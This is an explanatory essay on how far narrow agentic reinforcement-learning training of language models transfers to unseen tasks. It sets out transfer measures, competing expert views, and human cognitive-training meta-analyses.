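# How far training language models on narrow agentic skills generalizes

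## Agentic training and the measurement of transfer

A language model is a program that predicts text. An agent is a language model that issues a command, receives the result and uses it to choose the next command, until it finishes the job or runs out of turns. The software that supplies the model's tools, prompts and control loop is called a harness. AI developers now train models directly for this kind of work. This agentic training is further training on tasks in which the model takes a series of actions and receives their results, such as filling in a web form or repairing a faulty program. It takes place in an environment, which is a simulated or real workspace with tasks, permitted actions and usually an automatic grader. Liu, Guan and colleagues point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) that environments are expensive to build, and sometimes impossible to build for private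 company software. Developers therefore train on a small part of the work that users will later ask for, and the value of the training depends a good deal on how it affects performance on the rest.

Suppose a developer trains a model to operate a calculator, a text editor and a calendar by reading screenshots and moving a cursor. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (2024) describes a similar set-up, in which training on a few simple programs generalized faster than the company's researchers had expected. The developer then tests the model on a spreadsheet program, which was not part of the training but also has menus, things to click and files to save. The next test has no graphical interface. The model must find out why a company's nightly backup keeps failing by typing commands and reading logs. Skill at finding buttons is useless for this task, but a habit of checking whether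 the last action worked might help, if training produced one. The training could generalize to the backup task and improve the model's performance, but it could also have no effect or make performance worse.

### The stages of training

The answer depends partly on what the model could do beforehand. Training begins with pretraining, in which, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The procedure adjusts the model's weights, the millions to more than a trillion numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the sum

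log P(token | the tokens before it)

taken over the whole text. A pretrained model can continue a shell script or describe an online shop. It has had hardly any practice at using either. Pretraining data usually contains almost no agent interactions, according to Singhal, Jennings and colleagues of NVIDIA in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026).

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded examples of good behaviour. For an agent, these are whole sessions of commands and results, often produced by a stronger model. Van Duijn and colleagues place the first training in tool use at this stage. Many developers then use preference tuning, which shapes tone and safety more than skill at tasks. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring ones more likely. RL is simplest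 when a program can check the outcome, for instance by running a test on repaired code.

Developers of frontier models have lately added a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning, which complicates any study of transfer. Singhal and colleagues describe a midtraining mixture that is mostly natural records of software engineering, but a tenth of it is agent sessions covering software repair, terminal use, search and general tool use. A model that has been through such a stage already has experience with all of these tasks. If an experimenter then trains it with RL in one environment and tests it in another, the second environment is new only relative to the RL training. Experiments on agents almost always measure the effect of one training stage on top of all the others, so the result depends heavily on the starting model, meaning the model as it stood before the training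 under study.

### One step of reinforcement learning

In a simulated shop, a model might be given the task of buying a blue kettle for under £30. The training software has the model attempt the task several times, say eight, as in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Each attempt runs in its own copy of the environment because actions change the environment, and one attempt's errors could otherwise disrupt the others (Wolfe, *Agentic RL*). In each copy, the model issues an action and the shop returns a new page, and this repeats until the model buys something or reaches a turn limit. The attempts differ because the model chooses its output partly at random. If two attempts end with the right kettle and the other six end with a red one, one over the price limit, or nothing, the grader gives the two successes a score of 1 and the six failures 0.

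The average score in the group is 0.25. The software compares each attempt with that average, so a success stands 0.75 above it and a failure 0.25 below. Liu and colleagues, like many others, also divide by the spread of the scores:

advantage of an attempt = (its score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

With a standard deviation of 0.43, the successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. The software then adjusts the weights so that every action in the two successful attempts becomes somewhat more probable in the situation where the model took it, and every action in the six failures somewhat less probable. A cap limits how much a single update can gain by shifting these probabilities, and the version that Liu and colleagues use adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. The cycle then repeats with new attempts, for 150 steps in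 their experiments.

DeepSeek introduced this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, requires a second network, the critic, to estimate how well an attempt should go. The group method uses the group average instead. It is the most common choice for agents, but Wolfe notes that GLM-5.2's developers went back to a critic because their harness split very long attempts into uneven numbers of pieces, which made attempts within a group awkward to compare.

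All the actions in an attempt share one advantage, so an attempt that finds the right kettle makes any pointless detour along the way more likely, as well as the search that found it. This crude sharing of credit matters for transfer because the update strengthens general and local habits alike. It reinforces reading the price before buying, which would help in any shop, and also clicking at the top right, which helps only because this shop has its "buy" button there. The procedure itself doesn't favour the general habit, although a varied set of tasks may reward it more often.

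With this method, the model also learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed, since each score then equals the average. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) accepts a group only if it contains at least one right answer and one wrong one. In practice, this kind of RL therefore improves a model on tasks it already manages some of the time.

### Near, far and negative transfer

Psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century, and research on language models borrows their vocabulary. In *Transfer of Learning* (1992), Perkins and Salomon define transfer as learning in one context affecting performance in another. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that closely resemble the trained ones, as when learning to drive a car helps someone drive a truck. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with the trained ones in content, setting or form, as would be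 the case if learning chess made someone a better political strategist. *Cognitive Training*, a review of attempts to raise general mental ability, gives studying algebra to get better at geometry as an example of near transfer and studying algebra to get better at Chinese as an example of far transfer.

Negative transfer is a loss on one task caused by training on another. For example, someone learning a second language may use the word order of their first and get sentences wrong. Perkins and Salomon regard this as a minor problem for schools, since learners correct such errors with experience of the new subject. This reasoning does not apply to a model whose weights stay fixed after training. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues saw scores fall in unseen environments while they rose in the training environment, and they designed their study around preventing this loss.

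They also complain, fairly, that the word "generalization" is used too broadly. Some papers use it for moving from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay, and some for moving from shopping to mathematics. They think much of the published evidence that RL generalizes is of the first kind, which is little help in predicting whether training on office software will help with the broken backup.

### How two tasks can differ

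Perkins and Salomon call "near" and "far" transfer "intuitive notions that resist precise codification". The best-known attempt to define them more precisely is the taxonomy Barnett and Ceci proposed in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002). They thought the long argument over far transfer had stalled because researchers were comparing unlike cases, and they set out nine dimensions on which a case of transfer can vary.

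Three of the nine dimensions concern content, or what transfers. The first is whether the learned skill is a fixed routine or a general principle. The second is whether the change in performance is one of speed, accuracy or approach. The third is memory demand, which depends on whether people are told which skill to use or must recall it and recognise that it applies. The other six dimensions concern context: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting, and the modality, meaning the form of the material and of the answer.

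One case can be near on some of these dimensions and far on others. Kaminske and colleagues, in *Transfer* (2020), imagine a student who learns basic genetics in a biology course and then, over the winter break, discusses with a relative whether a baby will have brown eyes. The knowledge is almost the same and the gap in time is short, but the place is quite different. The modality is too, since the student has gone from reading and exam questions to a conversation.

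Most of this applies to agents with some adaptation. An agent may learn a fixed sequence of clicks or a general habit of checking results. Training may raise its success rate or only reduce the number of steps it takes. The prompt may name the right tool or leave the choice to the agent. Place corresponds to the application or environment, and modality corresponds to the interface, which might use screenshots and cursor movements or typed commands and text. Elapsed time has the weakest counterpart because weights do not decay, though later training can overwrite them. These distinctions lead to four kinds of test for the model trained on three office programs.

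| Test | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New task in the same environment | The programs, the screen, the permitted actions | The request, such as a different appointment in the calendar |
| New application | Screenshots, cursor, office work | Layout, menus and rules, as in the spreadsheet |
| New interface | The job | The form of results and actions, as when the model edits the same calendar by typed commands |
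| New kind of work | Working in steps towards a goal | The knowledge required and often the interface too, as in the backup job |

The rows are not strictly ordered by difficulty. A model that can do a job may still fail when the interface changes, and even a change of harness can matter. Singhal and colleagues collected sessions from more than ten harnesses because sessions from a single one transfer poorly to others. The taxonomy also omits workflow length. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models on workflows of at most 14 tool calls and tested them on workflows of up to 28. It also ran separate tests on new combinations of familiar environments and on less similar outside tasks.

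How similar two tasks look is also an unreliable guide to transfer between them. Liu and colleagues tested models in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where the agent handles objects and instruments. Training on Sokoban, a grid puzzle about pushing boxes, transferred to SciWorld better than training on ALFWorld, a simulated household whose tasks look much more like laboratory work. Labels such as "near" and "far" describe how the tasks look to the experimenter, so they are at best guesses about what the tasks have in common for the model.

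### The transfer ratio

To put a number on transfer, Xi and colleagues separate two quantities. The held-in gain is the improvement over the starting model in the environment used for training. The held-out gain is the average improvement in environments not used for it. An untouched copy of the starting model can take the same tests, which does part of the job that an active control group does in studies of people. Dividing one gain by the other gives a convenient summary:

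transfer ratio = held-out gain ÷ held-in gain

A ratio of 1 means that the model improved as much in the other environments as in the trained one, 0 means that its average performance in the others did not change, and a negative ratio means that it got worse in them while improving in the trained one.

In an invented example, the office model's success rate on the three trained programs rises from 20% to 60%, a held-in gain of 40 points. Its success rate also rises from 30% to 46% on the spreadsheet (+16) and from 40% to 42% on searching files by typed command (+2), but falls from 25% to 19% on the backup job (−6). These last three changes average 4 points, so the ratio is 4 ÷ 40, or 0.10. A reader who sees only the ratio would miss the 16-point gain on the spreadsheet and the 6-point loss on the backup job.

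A ceiling on scores can distort the ratio by limiting either gain. Had the spreadsheet score started at 92%, it could have risen by at most 8 points, however much the model had learned. If instead the score on the trained programs had started at 85% and reached 95%, the held-in gain would be 10 points, and the same 4-point gain elsewhere would give a ratio of 0.40. A held-in gain that is small for any other reason also raises the ratio. Xi and colleagues trained a model with three billion weights separately in each of five text environments. Training in SearchQA, which poses questions to answer with a search engine, added an average of 4.7 points elsewhere, and training in ALFWorld added 4.9. The held-in gains were 18.1 and 78.6 points, giving ratios of 0.26 and 0.06. Training in SearchQA therefore looks about four times as transferable, mostly because its held-in gain was smaller.

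Gains from different starting scores are hard to compare, even far from the ceiling. A ten-point rise doubles the successes if it starts at 10% but halves the failures if it starts at 80%, and nobody has shown that the two gains are worth the same. In the study by Xi and colleagues, the smaller model started at 13% in ALFWorld and at 62% in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, so their averages combine gains from very different starting scores. A score of zero hides negative transfer because it cannot fall, and it can stay at zero while the model gets closer to succeeding. Liu and colleagues had a model that scored near zero in two of their four environments, so they had to warm it up before they could measure transfer. They used 20 steps of RL in a simulated web shop and, for SciWorld, fine-tuning on expert demonstrations. After the warm-up, those environments were no longer wholly new to the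 model.

A high starting score does not always explain a small gain, though. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands, then tested its predictions in three other domains. Predictions of responses from external tools improved by only 5.0 points, from what the paper calls a high baseline of 53.5. Predictions in software engineering improved by 11.5 points from a similar baseline of 52.0. The gain may have been smaller for tools because they have less in common with the terminal.

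The choice of held-out environments can change the sign of the result. When Xi and colleagues trained their smaller model in BabyAI, its score rose by 24.7 points in BabyAI and 13.1 in WebShop, a simulated online shop, but fell by 8.7 in ALFWorld. The transfer ratio would be 0.53 if WebShop were the only held-out environment and −0.35 if ALFWorld were. Over all four held-out environments, it is 0.06. Barnett and Ceci called it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer in people because two situations can differ in so many ways. The same objection applies to a transfer ratio published without its list of held-out environments.

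## Three views of what narrow training produces

After training, the office model can operate a calculator, a text editor and a calendar. People who build language models or publicly argue about them give three accounts of what it has gained. On the narrow view, it has learned to use three programs and little else. On the variety view, three programs are too few to teach general skills, but thousands of different environments would teach them. On the pretraining view, the model could already do most of what the work requires, and training made it do so reliably. How far the improvement extends therefore depends, on this view, on the starting model.

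Few people hold one of these views in pure form, and several combine parts of two. Most of the arguments come from essays and long interviews.

### The narrow view

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks that AI companies' own training programmes show how little their models generalize. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he addressed people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years and are also enthusiastic about the growth of RL on top of language models. He defines AGI as, for example, a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

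1. AI companies are building particular skills into their models before release. A whole supply chain of firms makes environments that teach a model to navigate a web browser or write a financial model in Excel.
2. Either models will soon learn on the job, directing their own learning, or they will not.
3. If they will, this advance training is pointless, because a model could pick up the browser and the spreadsheet at work.
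4. If they will not, AGI is not near, because nobody can rehearse in advance everything that a job requires.

Patel spends much of the essay arguing that a model can't be trained in advance for everything a job requires. He recalls a dinner where a biologist described examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel agrees, but objects that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training, as would the next small task in the same laboratory. Employers value people because they don't need separate training for each of these tasks. A worker does a hundred things a day that call for judgement and local knowledge, and these tasks differ between workers and from one day to the next.

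Patel finds the same problem in robotics. A person with very little practice can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so the hardware is not the main obstacle. A system that learned as people do could control the robots instead. Because no such system exists, developers have to go into a thousand homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that training a skill in advance saves effort even if models can learn on the job, because a company trains once and every copy of the model then has the skill. Patel grants this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, which softens the claim that the training would be pointless, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. The second is that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, and a million copies of it could then work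 out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. He adds that an automated researcher doesn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills, and infers that if companies train for those skills anyway, they must expect their models to keep generalizing poorly.

Patel also quotes Beren Millidge, who draws a similar conclusion from the billions of dollars that developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and example answers. Millidge compares this with the era of expert systems, when programmers turned specialists' thinking directly into code. Developers' heavy reliance on experts moved Millidge "slightly" towards expecting AGI later.

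Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, asked in Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) why models did so well on hard tests while their economic effect lagged so far behind. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and, when told about that, bring back the first.

Sutskever's explanation compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. When Sutskever asked which would have the better career, Patel picked the second, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competitive programming problem ever set and then generate variations. On this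 view, it is unsurprising that a model trained this way can readily recall every algorithm but does not become a good programmer more generally.

Sutskever suspects that the choice of environments makes the problem worse. Pretraining used all the available text, but with RL, developers have to choose what to train on. Those who want good results at a model's release may take ideas from published tests. A test that inspired a training environment then measures something close to near transfer, even if it was designed to measure something else.

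One remedy would be to add environments that reward good judgement about a codebase as well as contest results. Patel suggested another, a training method that lets a model learn in one environment and improve elsewhere. Sutskever thinks the problem is fundamental, because models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He says evolution may have given people a head start in sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and robustly, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people probably just have a better way of learning. He believes machines could have it too, although he declined to discuss how, so his pessimism applies to current training methods and not necessarily to later ones.

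### Automating office work one skill at a time

Narrow training might still have large effects if developers do enough of it. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, argued this in 2025 in Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, as a fallback case, since both expected progress to continue. Bricken said that if progress stopped altogether and models stayed "spiky", excellent at some things and poor at others, he would still expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model". His reasons were that these tasks are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms would be enough, given enough of the right data, because the cost would be trivial compared with white-collar salaries.

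When Patel asked what data they had in mind, Douglas described a range of possibilities, the most ambitious being pretraining on recordings of every screen in America. Developers could then use RL on long jobs with results that are easy to judge, such as whether a website stays up and whether people like it. A model trained on recordings of thousands of people running websites is much more likely to produce the occasional success that RL needs.

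Bricken also doubted that people learn as easily as the comparison with models implies, since someone who has never used Photoshop would struggle to edit a photo in it and would probably look for a video demonstration. Patel answered that models surely already get at least that much data on every task.

Patel's macrophage story, from later the same year, can be read as a reply to the two Anthropic researchers. They picture a long but finite list of tasks, each worth paying to train a model on. Patel thinks every laboratory and office has its own list, which keeps changing. Training task by task could therefore automate much of a job whose tasks are mostly the same across employers, such as filing standard tax returns, but it would do much worse on a job whose tasks are mostly specific to each employer.

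### The variety view

Mechanize says it builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI developers. Its founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, agree with much of the narrow view as a description of training in 2025. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), they write that the abilities this training produces "generalize poorly" and that performance deteriorates quickly outside the contexts used in training. They blame the small number of environments and expect the problem to shrink as the number grows.

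Barnett and colleagues argue by analogy with the history of language models. Before OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, developers got the best results by pretraining a model on general text and then fine-tuning it separately for each task. GPT-3, a much larger model, could attempt a new task given a few examples in its prompt, and it often did better than models fine-tuned for that task. Barnett and colleagues think RL is still at the earlier stage, with developers painstakingly fine-tuning models in specialised environments. They expect training across thousands of diverse environments to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

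The two habits from the simulated shop suggest why variety might have this effect. In a thousand shops with different layouts, clicking at the top right would usually fail but reading the price would still work, so training would keep strengthening only the second habit.

The founders also estimate how much training this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes a problem, a person working without a break would need about six years to do them. Writing GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of training text would take tens of thousands of years. The RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and the founders take 6 × 10²⁶ as comparable to what a leading developer spends on pretraining. If the model makes as many attempts at each task as before, and training goes over the tasks as many times, the supply of tasks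 has to grow in proportion:

6 years × (6 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6 × 10²³) = 6,000 years

They estimate that it would take on the order of 10,000 years of human work, similar to the effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V. They say the figure is uncertain because making more attempts at each task would use the same amount of computing on fewer tasks.

GPT-3's developers could train it on text that people had already put on the internet. No comparable supply of training environments exists, so Barnett and colleagues propose making them from existing software. In their method, replication training, a model receives a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically. A grader compares the result with the original. The first targets would be simple command-line tools, followed by websites, professional software and games. A long replication task rewards a model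 for following instructions exactly, noticing its own earlier mistakes and maintaining quality through work that might take a person a month. Those habits could help the office model with the broken backup, even though that job doesn't involve copying software.

The founders acknowledge that good tests are hard to write and that programmers seldom need to copy a program exactly. They also doubt that replication training will lead to the full automation of labour, because a model that is excellent at software may still be poor at management and at planning outside software. They describe it as a bridge to some later method. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reported that Barnett thought it could take 10 to 20 years to train agents for any computer-based job, while the other two founders thought 20 to 30. The company has a commercial interest in the variety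 view, and Google seems to have taken its work seriously. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* reported that Google was in talks to license some of the company's technology and hire some of its staff.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a similar historical parallel when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. According to a summary on the website Summify, he said that early models trained on narrow collections of text, such as fan fiction, coped badly with other kinds of writing. Models began to generalize when developers trained them on text from across the internet, and he expects the same of RL as its tasks become more varied. In another summary, *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, Amodei responds to the question of why anyone would build environments for skills such as using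 Slack. He said the aim is broad exposure, not coverage of every skill, and pointed to GPT-2, which could continue a linear regression it had never seen in training. If companies think this way, a spreadsheet environment is one sample among thousands, and building it is weak evidence that they expect poor generalization.

Some researchers disagree about what counts as variety. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that developers have mostly collected more attempts, or more tasks, under fixed rules of interaction. They think this leaves agents brittle, and that developers should widen the range of rules. For the office model, ten thousand more appointments in the same calendar would only add tasks, while a calendar in which a colleague must approve every change would add new rules. By this standard, replicating thousands of programs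 through the same terminal might provide less variety than the number of programs suggests.

Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* contains what may be the clearest short statement of the developers' bet. Developers expect that training on millions of tasks with checkable results, spread over thousands of environments, will create general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. But Patel thinks they are neglecting more valuable data, which models could gather by learning from the work they do for users.

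### The pretraining view

People who hold the pretraining view look first at what the model could do before RL. Douglas compared language models with the game-playing agents of about 2017, which made no visible progress for a long time because they had to discover the basic mechanics of their world before they could earn any reward. Language models skip this stage because pretraining has given them what he called a "wonderful prior" over the tasks people care about. Their scores can jump after very little RL, sometimes after training on a single example. Douglas doubts that one example teaches a model much that is new. He thinks it brings out habits, such as backtracking from a mistake and formatting the answer correctly, that then earn rewards on any task the model already partly knows how to do.

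Patel put a stronger version to his two guests. He said a Tsinghua University study had found that a base model without RL training, given enough tries, could answer questions as well as the RL-trained version. If so, RL only raises the chance of success on each try. Bricken replied that this matters a great deal in practice. An agent has so many possible actions at every step that getting it to concentrate on the reasonable ones is a large part of making it reliable. An agent that repairs the backup once in a thousand tries is not useful, even if it has the ability in some sense.

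Douglas accepted less of the argument. He suspected that the study had used far less compute for RL than had gone into training the base models. He also pointed out that DeepMind's Go and chess programs reached superhuman play through RL, so nothing in the method prevents it from adding knowledge. He comes closest to the pretraining view on the early stage of RL, when scores jump. After that, he thinks the model is probably "learning normal stuff".

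The pretraining view also implies that the same narrow training should generalize further in a better starting model. Bricken gave some reasons to expect this. Larger models learn from fewer demonstrations, and they also seem to form more general concepts. The Anthropic researchers said small models have separate neurons for different languages, while larger ones share more across languages. In one of Anthropic's models, Bricken's team found a pattern of activity that represented the Golden Gate Bridge in text, and the same pattern appeared when a colleague showed the model a photograph of the bridge.

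Shared concepts of this kind would let a trained habit apply in more situations. Suppose a model represents "the file did not save" the same way whether it learns this from a dialogue box or a log. Training it to respond properly to the dialogue box might then also help it respond to the log. Bricken thinks a small model rewarded for imitating certain behaviour may lack the capacity for such a general solution and is less likely to find one.

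It is hard to tell in advance what a particular starting model contains. Sutskever suggested that a model may fail at something because the pretraining data gave it little "support", but he called that a loose term and had no more precise one. Successes are hard to interpret for the same reason. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came entirely from later training. One can take this as proof that RL adds abilities, or as a sign that GPT-4o already had many abilities that earlier training had failed to bring out.

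### Greenblatt's reply to Patel

Patel's dilemma treats advance training and learning on the job as alternatives. In August 2026 he debated Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who thinks advance training can produce the ability to learn on the job. In Patel's *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt describes a huge number of training environments in which a model has to work out its situation, learn quickly from feedback and manage limited resources, and in which mistakes leave it worse off. He thinks a model trained in enough of them would learn the general skill of picking up a new context.

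Such a model could go to work at the chipmaker TSMC without having trained on TSMC's processes. It would learn the job there through something like a scaled-up version of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in its prompt or current session without any change to its weights. Greenblatt's reply belongs partly to the variety view, because it relies on a great many environments. It also has something in common with the pretraining view, since GPT-3 could already learn in context after pretraining, and RL would be developing an ability that the starting model had. If he is right, advance training would still be useful in a world where models learn on the job, because it would be how they became able to do so.

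Greenblatt sees a sign that this is already happening in how models learn a large codebase. He estimates that after an hour, a current model can understand the code as well as a person would after a few weeks, though much less well than someone who has worked on it for two years. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, from 2024 and early 2025, could perhaps match a person's understanding after a day. He also guesses that most training environments for Anthropic's Mythos look very different from the work people give the model, and that transfer and a small amount of realistic data make up the difference. He is an informed observer, but he presents these claims as his impressions.

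They also disagreed about what the developers' spending shows. By then Patel was stressing the money developers pay human experts, whose judgement they turn into environments and examples. Greenblatt thought that removing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference. He said environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers knew better which ones to build and had AI to help build them. He estimated that developers spent perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that oil accounts for only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it.

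Patel's main doubt was whether the training would carry over to distant fields. He said that the very clever people he knows are not that effective in fields they don't understand, and that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt asked how much time the graduate would have to learn. He believes that most fields are shallow enough for a quick generalist to become useful after some practice and advice. Patel also said that developers might not find out whether the training had carried over, because a trade negotiation or a profitable business can't be put into a container with an automatic grader. Greenblatt suggested testing models on environments kept out of training and on unfamiliar real tasks that last a few days.

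Greenblatt predicts that transfer will be "pretty good, but not amazing" in AI research, where developers can train on many small versions of the real job, and weaker in fields further from the training. Patel introduced the debate by writing that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that automated research could bring a large speed-up. But he remained doubtful about how far skills learned in checkable domains would carry into politics or management, which he called an empirical question.

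### What each view predicts

Experiments with only a few environments cannot distinguish the narrow view from the variety view, because under both views gains on unlike tasks should be small. Distinguishing them would require increasing the number of different environments, with the starting model and total amount of training fixed, to see whether the gain on held-out tasks keeps growing. Testing the pretraining view would require changing the starting model while keeping the environments fixed. The results could support more than one view, since variety and a stronger starting model could both help.

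None of the people quoted here has given a full list of predictions, so the entries below extend their arguments to cases some of them have not discussed.

| Question | Narrow view | Variety view | Pretraining view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large are the gains in unseen environments? | Small, except on close relatives of the trained tasks | Small after training in a few environments, large after training in thousands | Large where pretraining supplied the necessary knowledge and skills, small elsewhere |
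| What does more variety do? | Adds the skills practised in each new environment, with little benefit beyond them | Raises held-out gains, eventually even on unlike tasks | Brings out more of what the model can already do, then helps less and less |
| What does a stronger starting model do? | Raises scores before training, but hardly changes how far the training carries | Helps, but cannot replace varied training | Makes the same training carry further |
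| What does the model learn? | Routines suited to the trained tasks | General habits, such as recovering from errors and learning an unfamiliar environment | To use existing abilities more reliably and at the right time |

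## What meta-analyses of human training found

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments in which people undergo training similar to the office model's. Participants practise one demanding activity for several weeks, then take tests on other things. The activity might be chess, music lessons, a video game or a computer exercise for working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. Such cognitive training is meant to strengthen a general ability, which will then help at school and at work. Working memory looks like a good candidate because people with more of it tend to reason better and do better in their jobs.

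Some early experiments reported large benefits, but attempts to repeat them often found small benefits or none. Psychologists have tried to resolve the disagreement with meta-analyses.

### How a meta-analysis pools results

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one estimate. Because the studies use different tests, the analyst first converts each result into an effect size, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, whose *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019) is the broadest of these analyses, used a version called Hedges's g:

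g = (trained group's gain − control group's gain) ÷ standard deviation before training × [1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)]

N is the total number of participants, and the last factor corrects a slight overestimate in small samples. Suppose 20 people train their working memory, and the average number of digits they recall rises from 5.0 to 6.2. A control group of 20 goes from 5.0 to 5.6, perhaps because its members have seen the test before. The trained group gained 0.6 digits more. If the standard deviation was 1.5 digits before training, g is 0.40, or 0.39 after the correction.

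The analyst then averages the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In the simplest version, a study's weight is one divided by its sampling variance, a measure of how far chance is likely to have moved its result. This variance is about 0.10 for a study with 20 people in each group and about 0.01 for one with 200. If the small study finds an effect of 0.60 and the large one finds 0.05, the pooled estimate is

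(10 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.05) ÷ (10 + 100) = 0.10

A plain average would be 0.33.

The analyst also estimates how much the true effects differ between studies. Results vary by chance even when every study measures the same effect, so only the variation beyond that, known as true variance, needs an explanation. In *Cognitive Training*, Gobet and Sala retell a textbook demonstration of how easily chance can mislead. A computer simulated 30 studies of the link between job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, drawing every result at random from a population where the correlation was 0.33 and assigning the sizes of the organisations at random too. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and the link was statistically significant in 83% of the studies from large organisations but only half of those from small ones. A reader who didn't know the data were simulated could wrongly conclude that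 the size of an organisation affects the link.

A second-order meta-analysis pools the averages from several meta-analyses, such as one on chess training and one on music training, and estimates how much of the difference between them chance could produce. If chance could produce all of it, the difference in averages is not evidence that chess and music training differ in their effects. The method treats the meta-analyses as independent, so no study may appear in more than one.

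### How small studies and weak controls inflate results

In the experiments that Sala and colleagues collected, the median group had about 20 participants. With two groups of that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance only if the true effect is 0.8 or 0.9 standard deviations, which is much larger than one would expect from a few weeks of practice. Detecting a more realistic effect of 0.30 as reliably takes around 175 people per group, and hardly any experiment had that many. A small study that reports a significant benefit has therefore probably overestimated it. Publication bias further inflates the pooled average, because journals favour positive results and disappointing ones tend to stay unpublished.

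Analysts look for publication bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. One correction fits a line relating effect size to standard error and extends it to a standard error of zero, to estimate what an infinitely large study would find. Another, called trim and fill, estimates how many unfavourable results are missing and adds stand-ins for them.

Larger samples do not make up for a poor control group. A passive control group takes the same two tests as the trained group but does no training between them. Subtracting its gain removes the benefit of taking a test twice, but the trained participants may also do better because they expect to. An active control group therefore does another demanding activity that its members could believe will help them. For working-memory training, Gobet and Sala recommend a visual search task that gets harder as the person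 improves. Sala and colleagues did not count watching videos or filling in questionnaires as active controls.

A laboratory in Padua has tested one training programme on older adults in more than ten studies, nearly all of which found medium to large gains, even on tests unlike the training. The control participants often filled in biographical questionnaires. When other researchers compared the same programme with a demanding visual search task, they found a small gain on tests similar to the training and none on dissimilar tests. Gobet and Sala think the control groups probably explain the difference in results.

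### The pooled estimates

Sala and colleagues built three models. The first covers 99 samples of people who trained their working memory and then took memory tests, which counts as near transfer. The second covers 119 samples of people who did the same kind of training but took tests of reasoning, language, processing speed and similar abilities, which counts as far transfer. The third adds samples from studies of action video games, other video games, music, chess and exergames (games that combine mental and physical exercise) to those 119, for a total of 233. The analysis uses 1,555 effect sizes from 21,968 participants. Every study had a control group and a test before training, and none of the effect sizes relies on self-reported improvement.

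| Effect of training, in standard deviations | All control groups | All control groups, corrected for publication bias | Active control groups only | Active control groups only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-memory training, near transfer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working-memory training, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

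Near transfer remains with active controls and the correction for bias, but the effect of 0.19 is modest. It puts the average trained person ahead of about 58% of the control group, compared with 50% if training had no benefit. Under the same conditions, the effect was larger in typically developing children (0.49) than in children with learning disabilities (0.26), adults (0.14) or older adults (0.16).

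The estimated far-transfer effect is 0.12 without either precaution and almost zero with either one. In the third model, chance could explain all the differences between the ten groups of studies, so the results don't suggest that music works better than video games or that children benefit more than adults.

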